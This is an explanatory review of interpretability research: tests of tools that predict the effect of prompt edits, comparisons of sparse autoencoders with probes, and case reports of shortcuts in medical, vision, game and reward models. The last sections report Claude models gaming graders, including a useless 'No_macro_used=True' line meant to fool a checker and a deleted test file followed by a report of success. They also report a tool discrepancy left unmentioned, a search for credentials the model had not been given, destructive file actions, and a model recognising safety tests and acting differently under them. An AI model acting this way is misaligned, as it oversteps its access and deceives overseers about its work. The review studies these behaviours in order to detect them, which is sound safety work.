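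When the researchers varied how often Opus 4.8 could use a tool and how many words it could examine each time, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. The tools also did not help with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers put back the claims they had filtered out. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better instructions and settings made no difference either.

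The result is more convincing because the researchers were testing their own tools and had no obvious reason to want them to fail. Karvonen led the work on activation oracles, and the other three helped to develop the natural-language autoencoder.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the agent's verdicts. With the natural-language autoencoder, it changed its verdict on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

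In a useful case from an earlier run, Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that adding a requirement to reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The autoencoder's texts never mentioned whether a model can generate text. The agent correctly concluded that the added requirement would probably make no difference.

In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's texts described generating examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. The agent lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

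The tools' outputs usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit targeted and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's texts stated a causal link for three (0.6 per cent). Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the agent could infer from the conversation. Adding them to the agent's estimates raised AUROC by only 0.001.

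This may explain the contrast with planted behaviours. If a model is hiding a secret word, a tool can reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, and the agent knows to investigate it. In the randomNum case, the words "max" and "min" were already in the text. The agent needed to know whether they caused the error, which a list of concepts in the activations doesn't show. Even on planted behaviours, tools that read or altered activations added almost nothing on average in AuditBench.

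When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before answering, the agent's AUROC from the conversation alone was higher, at 0.87, and again no tool raised it. But the reasoning could be misleading. When asked to choose two programmes from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigating agent moved the show from the start of the list to the end, Qwen3-8B picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

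### Limits of the null result

The predicting agent could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out intervention because changing the prompt would mean running the experiment itself, and changing the activations would come close to that. Their result therefore doesn't apply to steering, or to methods that replace some activations and measure the effect. Causal links might also be easier to find in a model's weights than in its activations.

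The test covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit and doesn't need a tool to predict its effect. Interpretability tools are most valuable for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the checkable cases is a bad sign for the others, but their argument depends on the two kinds of case being similar.

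Nobody knows the highest score an agent could reach without running the edits, because some effects may be unpredictable. Part of the gap between an AUROC of 0.81 and a perfect score of 1 may therefore be impossible to close.

Training offers another way to predict a model's behaviour. After the team trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of claims about itself, the model predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone. A Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B did equally well, so Qwen3-8B's improvement did not seem to come from special access to its own workings. Training models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but they were confident and often wrong, which misled stronger models.

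Later work has not overturned the null result. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026) reports a related finding from a single setting, that reconstructing activations better does not necessarily mean reconstructing behaviour better. Bazzani and Mossing's results with natural-language autoencoders suggest the same.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

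A tool can also not be worth using because a simpler method works better. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. Their baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They compared it with a probe that used only a few of the sparse autoencoder's features.

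The team expected the features to do better than a linear probe on unfamiliar requests. A probe can draw on every activation, including many that reflect shortcuts in the training data, while a few well-chosen features might capture only the concepts that matter. They tested this on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A probe with a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. One with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

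The features did help the researchers clean their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples included questions. Correcting such faults probably also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates what the features contributed.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or a name belonged to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the method that did best on separate validation data, first from five standard kinds of probe and then from the same five plus probes built on sparse autoencoder features. This imitated someone choosing among methods without seeing the test results. Trying many sparse autoencoders and reporting the best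 test score would have overstated their performance.

Adding the feature probes slightly lowered the average test score. On average, they did not help when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, they also did no better when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99) but detected its French translation much less well (0.64).

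Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make a method look successful. Feature probes that read only the last word of a text beat the standard probes on 2.2 per cent of tasks. When the feature probes could use the whole text but the standard probes still saw only the last word, the feature probes won on 19.6 per cent of a sample of 60 tasks. This fell to 8.7 per cent once the standard probes could also use the whole text.

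Simple probes also matched some of the apparent successes at finding faulty data. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a punctuation feature revealed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, which gave classifiers a shortcut. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe over a large collection of text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. In a grammar dataset, both methods picked out sentences with wrong labels, though a single feature classified these sentences considerably better than the ordinary probe.

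### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but argue that they come from the wrong kind of task. A researcher who wants to detect harmful requests already knows the concept and can train a probe on examples of it. There is little reason to expect a sparse autoencoder's features to do better, because the autoencoder loses some of the information in the original activations. But researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and researchers can look for those that answer their question.

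Their main example is hypothesis generation, such as finding out what makes people click on news headlines. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method's three steps. A sparse autoencoder converts each text into a list of active features. A statistical model selects the few features that best predict the outcome. A language model then compares texts where a selected feature is strongly active with texts where it is inactive, and describes the difference. The resulting hypothesis might be that headlines about protests attract more clicks.

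According to Peng and colleagues, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older methods of text analysis, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful. Movva led that work too, so this is not an independent assessment. The method has a safeguard that detection lacks. Once a hypothesis is in words, researchers can test it without the feature by labelling the headlines directly. An unreliable feature may therefore waste their time without necessarily leading them to a false conclusion. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that social scientists have begun to use sparse autoencoders in this way.

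In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one model's features to label texts from any source. In one test, they added ten texts with an unusual combination of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. The features revealed the combination, while a language model that read the texts found such combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

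They also compared the answers of several AI models to the same prompts. Using the features, they found larger differences than with the language-model methods, which cost two to eight times as much. For instance, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. The researchers checked each proposed difference by having a language model label the answers directly. However, they mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash for such work, and a stronger model might find more by reading the texts.

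These successes concern patterns in text, either a model's training data or its answers. They support using sparse autoencoders to notice unexpected behaviour, but they don't show why a model behaves as it does. Neel Nanda, who worked on both negative studies and on Jiang and colleagues' work, makes the same distinction between discovery and detection in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the Google DeepMind team's change of direction.

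This distinction also limits what can be concluded about sparse autoencoders from the CHIVE result. The predicting agent was given a hypothesis to judge, so the test did not measure whether the tools could suggest one. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that suggesting causes for a known behaviour is the harder part, because language models could often guess causes that researchers had found with a natural-language autoencoder. However, sparse autoencoder features have outperformed at least some language models at a different task, searching a large collection of texts for behaviours that nobody has noticed.

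## Case reports: wrong targets and shortcuts found in trained models

A case report describes a fault that somebody found in one trained model. Nobody planted the fault, so a good report shows that inspecting a model can reveal a real problem, but not how often it does. If twenty teams inspect their models and only the team that finds something striking writes a paper, readers see one success and no failures. Developers are even less likely to report cases where an explanation misled them, because they may never discover the mistake.

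### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up one weight per feature.

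Another method learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalled asking the project's doctors about this rule. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma, often straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than average.

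The label in the records was whether a patient died after receiving the usual care. The doctors wanted to know how dangerous it would be to send the patient home:

what the model learned: P(death | patient's features, usual care)

what the doctors needed: P(death | patient's features, treatment at home)

Suppose 11 per cent of all patients die, while 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home. A model that predicts a 5 per cent risk for asthma patients is accurate, but a hospital that sends them home because of it makes them four times as likely to die. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the same model would suit a health insurer, which needs to know what happens under usual care.

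The project team chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct that by changing one weight. They could also have fixed the neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Nobody had found the asthma pattern inside the neural networks, but the team inferred that it was there because a readable model had learned it from the same data.

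Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalised additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. Besides the usual curve for each feature, it includes a small heat map for each of ten pairs of features:

risk score = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

This model had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method. It also rated asthma as lowering risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care, but had not yet confirmed it.

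An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the records can't show how much to raise it, and Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that collecting the right data would be unethical. The case is strong evidence that a readable model can expose a wrong target, but weaker evidence that the repair works, because nobody compared the edited model's predictions with what happens to asthma patients treated at home.

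### A source tag on photographs of horses

A model can also learn the wrong cue even when its training labels are correct. Researchers often call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

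Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a shortcut in a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared the classifier, which used an older technique, with a neural network. Both were very accurate on test images of horses. The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards through a model and divides its output f(x) among the d pixels of the image:

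R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

The highest scores were on the horse and rider for the neural network, but in the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner showing their source, and nobody had noticed that these tags appeared mainly on horse photographs.

The researchers confirmed the finding by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The paper's main text doesn't report a repaired classifier.

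Examining maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar maps. It revealed a fault in the neural network that had seemed sound. The network took square images, so the researchers had padded the borders, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a cue for aeroplanes. The researchers confirmed this by changing the padding method, which strongly affected the network's output. People had already examined maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing the problem, so this is a rare published example of manual inspection missing a fault.

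The team found a wrong target in a network that had learned to play the Atari game Pinball better than people. After long training, its maps no longer highlighted the flippers. When the researchers looked at the games, they saw the network nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely. A real machine would stop the game after a few strong shoves. The training rewarded points, and few people would count this way of earning them as playing pinball. The maps led the researchers to this strategy, but anyone watching a game would probably have noticed it too.

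### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

In medical imaging, the first sign of a shortcut has often been worse performance on data from another hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from these two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

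Even the 0.931 was suspicious, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH. If we pair every sick patient in the mixed test set with every healthy one, about 73 per cent of the pairs have a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. A rule that ignores the contents of the images and rates every Mount Sinai image as riskier than every NIH image gets all of these pairs right. It also gets half of the roughly 25 per cent of pairs from a single hospital right by chance, for an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

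They then trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty, so covering the token would not have removed the shortcut. These heatmaps show that the hospital could be identified from the image, but they don't show whether the pneumonia network used that information.

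Better evidence came from training new networks on sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital:

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the networks did better at the original hospitals and tended to do worse in Indiana. Equalizing pneumonia rates between the original hospitals removed this performance gap, which amounts to a repair, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. It would not remove cues within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish emergency department images from ward images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

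DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanations more. They built models imitating recently published COVID-19 detectors, whose developers had taken images of infected patients from one source and those of other patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models lost half their predictive performance on outside data. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models trained on images from a single region of Spain.

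Saliency maps for models that predict COVID-19 from chest X-rays sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that show the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the markers affected predictions by swapping them between images of infected and uninfected patients. The predictions moved in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image, where they tended to be in infected patients' X-rays, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues recommend better data and more clinically relevant labels, but did not repair the models.

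Other researchers look for such cues before training a diagnostic model, which doesn't require explaining a finished one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays and found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one, COVIDx. The other three, which medical professionals had assembled, did not have these shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a free tool that checks large collections and flags images for people to review.

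### A game agent that runs right

In the video game CoinRun, an agent must avoid hazards and collect a coin at the end of each level. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined an agent that failed only about one level in 200. The researchers traced how objects detected in a middle layer affected the agent's estimate of its chance of success. At one point this estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because the agent mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The error was too brief to affect its play.

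To test their analysis rather than repair the agent, Hilton and colleagues edited its weights to stop it detecting buzzsaws through the feature they had identified. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other failures hardly changed. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them. The edited agent must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so the analysis was right but incomplete.

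They also trained agents on only 100 levels. In one of these agents, the features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the agent seemed to have memorised how long each level took. Agents trained this way completed nearly all of their training levels but only 62 to 64 per cent of new ones, so testing them on new levels would have revealed the problem.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found a more serious fault with a different test. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents on a slightly different version of CoinRun and then moved the coin. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right.

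Langosco and colleagues then examined the agent's internal estimate of future reward. It was highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Attribution maps of this estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The maps covered only the part of the network that estimates reward, and the part that chooses actions had learned something different. A developer relying on the maps alone could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the agent's goal.

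Placing the coin in a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the fault and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

### Biases in reward models

A shortcut in a reward model can affect every language model trained with its scores. Developers train reward models on people's preferences between answers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) traces several known biases to accidental correlations in these preferences, such as certain keywords in preferred answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that reward models can favour answers that are long, sound confident or agree with the user, whether or not they are correct.

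Several recent methods use sparse autoencoders to examine reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) generates pairs of answers that differ in format or style, identifies the features related to that difference, and suppresses them when the reward model scores an answer, without retraining the model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a new reward model from sparse features so that people can see what its scores depend on. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to detect and reduce unstable preferences.

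The formatting case is weaker evidence of discovery than the horse tag. Researchers already knew that reward models favour some formats, and *SteerRM* starts with examples of the difference it is meant to find. A developer could detect the bias by comparing the reward model's scores for both answers in each pair. The features are more useful for repair, because they give the developer something specific to switch off. But some formatting preferences are legitimate, such as numbered steps in a recipe. To show that the repair works, researchers need to check that the scores agree better with independent judgements of quality, not just that they depend less on format.

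### Health costs in place of health needs

Researchers found one of the most consequential wrong targets without examining how the model computes its scores. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital to study one widely used algorithm. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored in the top 3 per cent for its programme.

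Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. The researchers estimate that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who are Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

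The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the highest 5 per cent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so a test of its cost predictions would have revealed little wrong.

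Feature attribution might not have helped either. The important features would probably have included past costs and diagnoses, which are sensible predictors of both future costs and future illness. The researchers could trace the fault to the choice of label because they knew what the label was. An auditor without that information could still have found the disparity in health, but would have had more trouble explaining it.

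To confirm the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, and few of the cases found by inspection have a repair measured this well.

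### Which faults better tests would have caught

None of these faults would have been obvious from accuracy on more data of the original kind. The table gives a judgement, based on the published details, of whether other tests would have revealed them:

| Fault | Data from elsewhere | Test aimed at the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers pneumonia risk | Not where asthma patients get the same care | Unethical to run |
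| Tag on horse photographs | Yes, if the photographs have no tags | Yes, by removing the tag |
| Padding around aeroplanes | Probably not | Yes, by changing the padding |
| Hospital of origin in pneumonia X-rays | Yes | Yes, by equalising pneumonia rates |
| Markers in COVID-19 X-rays | Partly | Yes, by swapping markers |
| Running right in CoinRun | Only if the coin is elsewhere | Yes, by moving the coin |
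| Formatting bias in reward models | Only if good answers vary in format | Yes, by reformatting answers |
| Health costs in place of needs | Not if the test measures costs | Yes, by comparing health |

A targeted test would have found the fault in all but one of these cases, but someone has to think of the test first. The photographs of horses had been available for years before a map drew attention to the tag. Inspection was therefore useful even though a simple edit could have revealed the same fault.

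Testing a model on data from another source does not reveal a shortcut that also works there. New aeroplane photographs would probably also have blue sky at their borders, and so would get the same padding. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both familiar and new hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both, a detector could use sex as a cue and still do well on X-rays from the new hospitals.

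The most troublesome cues of this kind come from medical treatment. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube and would do well at any hospital whose X-rays show patients after treatment, but in an emergency department it might miss patients who don't have a tube yet. As with asthma, the records show patients after doctors have acted, but the prediction is needed before then. A saliency map that highlights the tube could reveal this fault to a reader who knows what the tube is for.

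## Case reports: faults traced inside language models

Language models also develop faults that nobody planted, and their developers can look for the cause in the training data as well as in the activations. Anthropic has published several cases involving its Claude models. Outsiders can't repeat these investigations because they lack access to the models' activations and training data.

### Russian replies to English prompts

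Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one case, in which the prompt mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. They used their natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into text. The texts described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian, even for activations before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

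They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. In each one, the texts mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began to write in it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the tool was not naming languages at random.

Because the model settled on a language so early and on so little evidence, the researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint cues. The researchers later found such examples, which are a specification gap in the training data. This is the best-supported of Anthropic's cases, because the faulty examples are evidence that doesn't depend on the tool. But the paper doesn't report retraining the model without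 them, so we don't know how much of the problem they caused.

### A wrong tool result, silently ignored

An automated audit showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, the user asked the model to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The answer was right, but the user would have wrongly assumed that it came from the tool.

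The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had computed 491 while processing the question and later used that answer. They mentioned deception only when the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model processed the problem, contributed more to the output than a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's result. This supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but not the explanation of why the model did not mention 492. The check is also less independent than the one in the Russian case, because both methods use the same model's activations. The researchers do not report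 a fix.

In a third case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave 48 as the answer to a problem although its own calculations kept producing 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer to the problem, and they used the autoencoder to investigate.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to study emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on bad examples. They compared a model's activations before and after such training, for example on insecure computer code, and found several features associated with types of character, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. The feature could also help predict which models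 would misbehave.

The researchers repaired misaligned models by training them on a few hundred good examples. This ordinary fine-tuning doesn't require knowledge of the feature, so the feature contributed more to the diagnosis than to the repair. The fault also falls between a planted one and a natural one, because the researchers chose the bad examples deliberately but those examples didn't demonstrate the wider misbehaviour.

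### Problems found during training

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, describes how researchers used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour to monitor training. They flagged transcripts in which a feature was unusually active, used a model to group them, and read the most worrying ones.

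One flagged task required the model to delete files, but a bug had left it without the tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature labelled as guilt over wrongdoing was active. Rewarding this could unintentionally teach a model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic sometimes corrected problems found this way, but it doesn't say how many of them researchers would have found by searching the transcripts without the features.

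The same card shows that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. In one session, a feature for unsafe code was active while the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. Strengthening that feature strongly suppressed the search, so a developer who switched it off to make the model safer might have made it more reckless. In other experiments, researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and let it continue from there. Destructive actions became more common when the researchers strengthened patterns for calm emotions, and rarer when they strengthened patterns for frustration or paranoia.

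### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During training, a model can learn to get high scores from graders without doing the task well. One of Mythos Preview's training tasks prohibited macros. The model used them anyway and added a line to its script, No_macro_used=True, that had no function. The autoencoder's texts described the line as a trick to mislead a checker, although the model had written nothing about being graded.

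In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The texts mentioned a grader at about 10 per cent of the words, and some described worry about being penalised. Sparse autoencoder features indicated rule-breaking but not awareness of a grader.

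A careful reader of these transcripts could have seen the useless line and the deleted file. The autoencoder added a possible motive, but Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about graders affected the model's behavior.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run such a test on Opus 4.6, in an artificial setting. The user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the autoencoder's text, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

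Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports a broader study of coding tasks, using a somewhat different version of the model. The autoencoder's texts mentioned graders more often in tasks where researchers thought the grader was easier to exploit, and in those tasks the mentions became more common as training went on. When the researchers suppressed activation patterns associated with grading, the model's reward fell, and it became less likely to advertise its own good conduct, declare that it had followed the instructions, or present minor decisions as judgement calls.

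This is good evidence of a specification gap, because training had partly rewarded the appearance of careful work. But awareness of the grader was not the only cause. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, these habits became less common, but references to graders fell only modestly. The effects were mostly on style, and Anthropic made no changes to training in direct response.

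### Tests that the model recognises

Safety tests are meant to show how a model will behave in real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The specification gap is then in the test, and a good score doesn't reveal it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is having an affair and plans to shut it down, and researchers check whether it blackmails the engineer. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, but the autoencoder produced the text "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

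To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random words from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had another model check the autoencoder's texts for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one text showed such signs. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the checking model on 97 per cent of them.

By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, it never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive coding, 26 per cent for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations with users.

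The researchers chose the 5 per cent threshold because the tool had flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work at Anthropic, both about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate in such work could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. Evaluations just above the threshold may therefore not differ from real use.

The researchers checked whether their measure changed when suspicion should change, because nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested. Besides comparing tests with real use, they altered activation patterns associated with being tested. On all six evaluations, the measure rose when they strengthened these patterns and fell when they weakened them. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone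 in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These checks show that the measure rises and falls with suspicion, but they don't make it a calibrated rate. A figure of 26 per cent doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 26 per cent of the time, partly because the figure depends on how many words the researchers examine. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a test by mistake, independently of the others. The share of transcripts flagged in error would be

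1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

with 50 words per transcript, and about 26 per cent with 300. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly voiced suspicion, because 50 random words from a response of several thousand usually missed the relevant passage.

Anthropic examined each turn of its simulated safety conversations with Mythos Preview for signs that the model was aware of being tested. It found signs, mostly unspoken, in 7.6 per cent of turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 per cent. In real coding sessions, it found signs in only 7 of about 2,700 turns. When researchers suppressed patterns associated with being tested, an early version of the model misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping with harmful requests. This suggests that the ordinary tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

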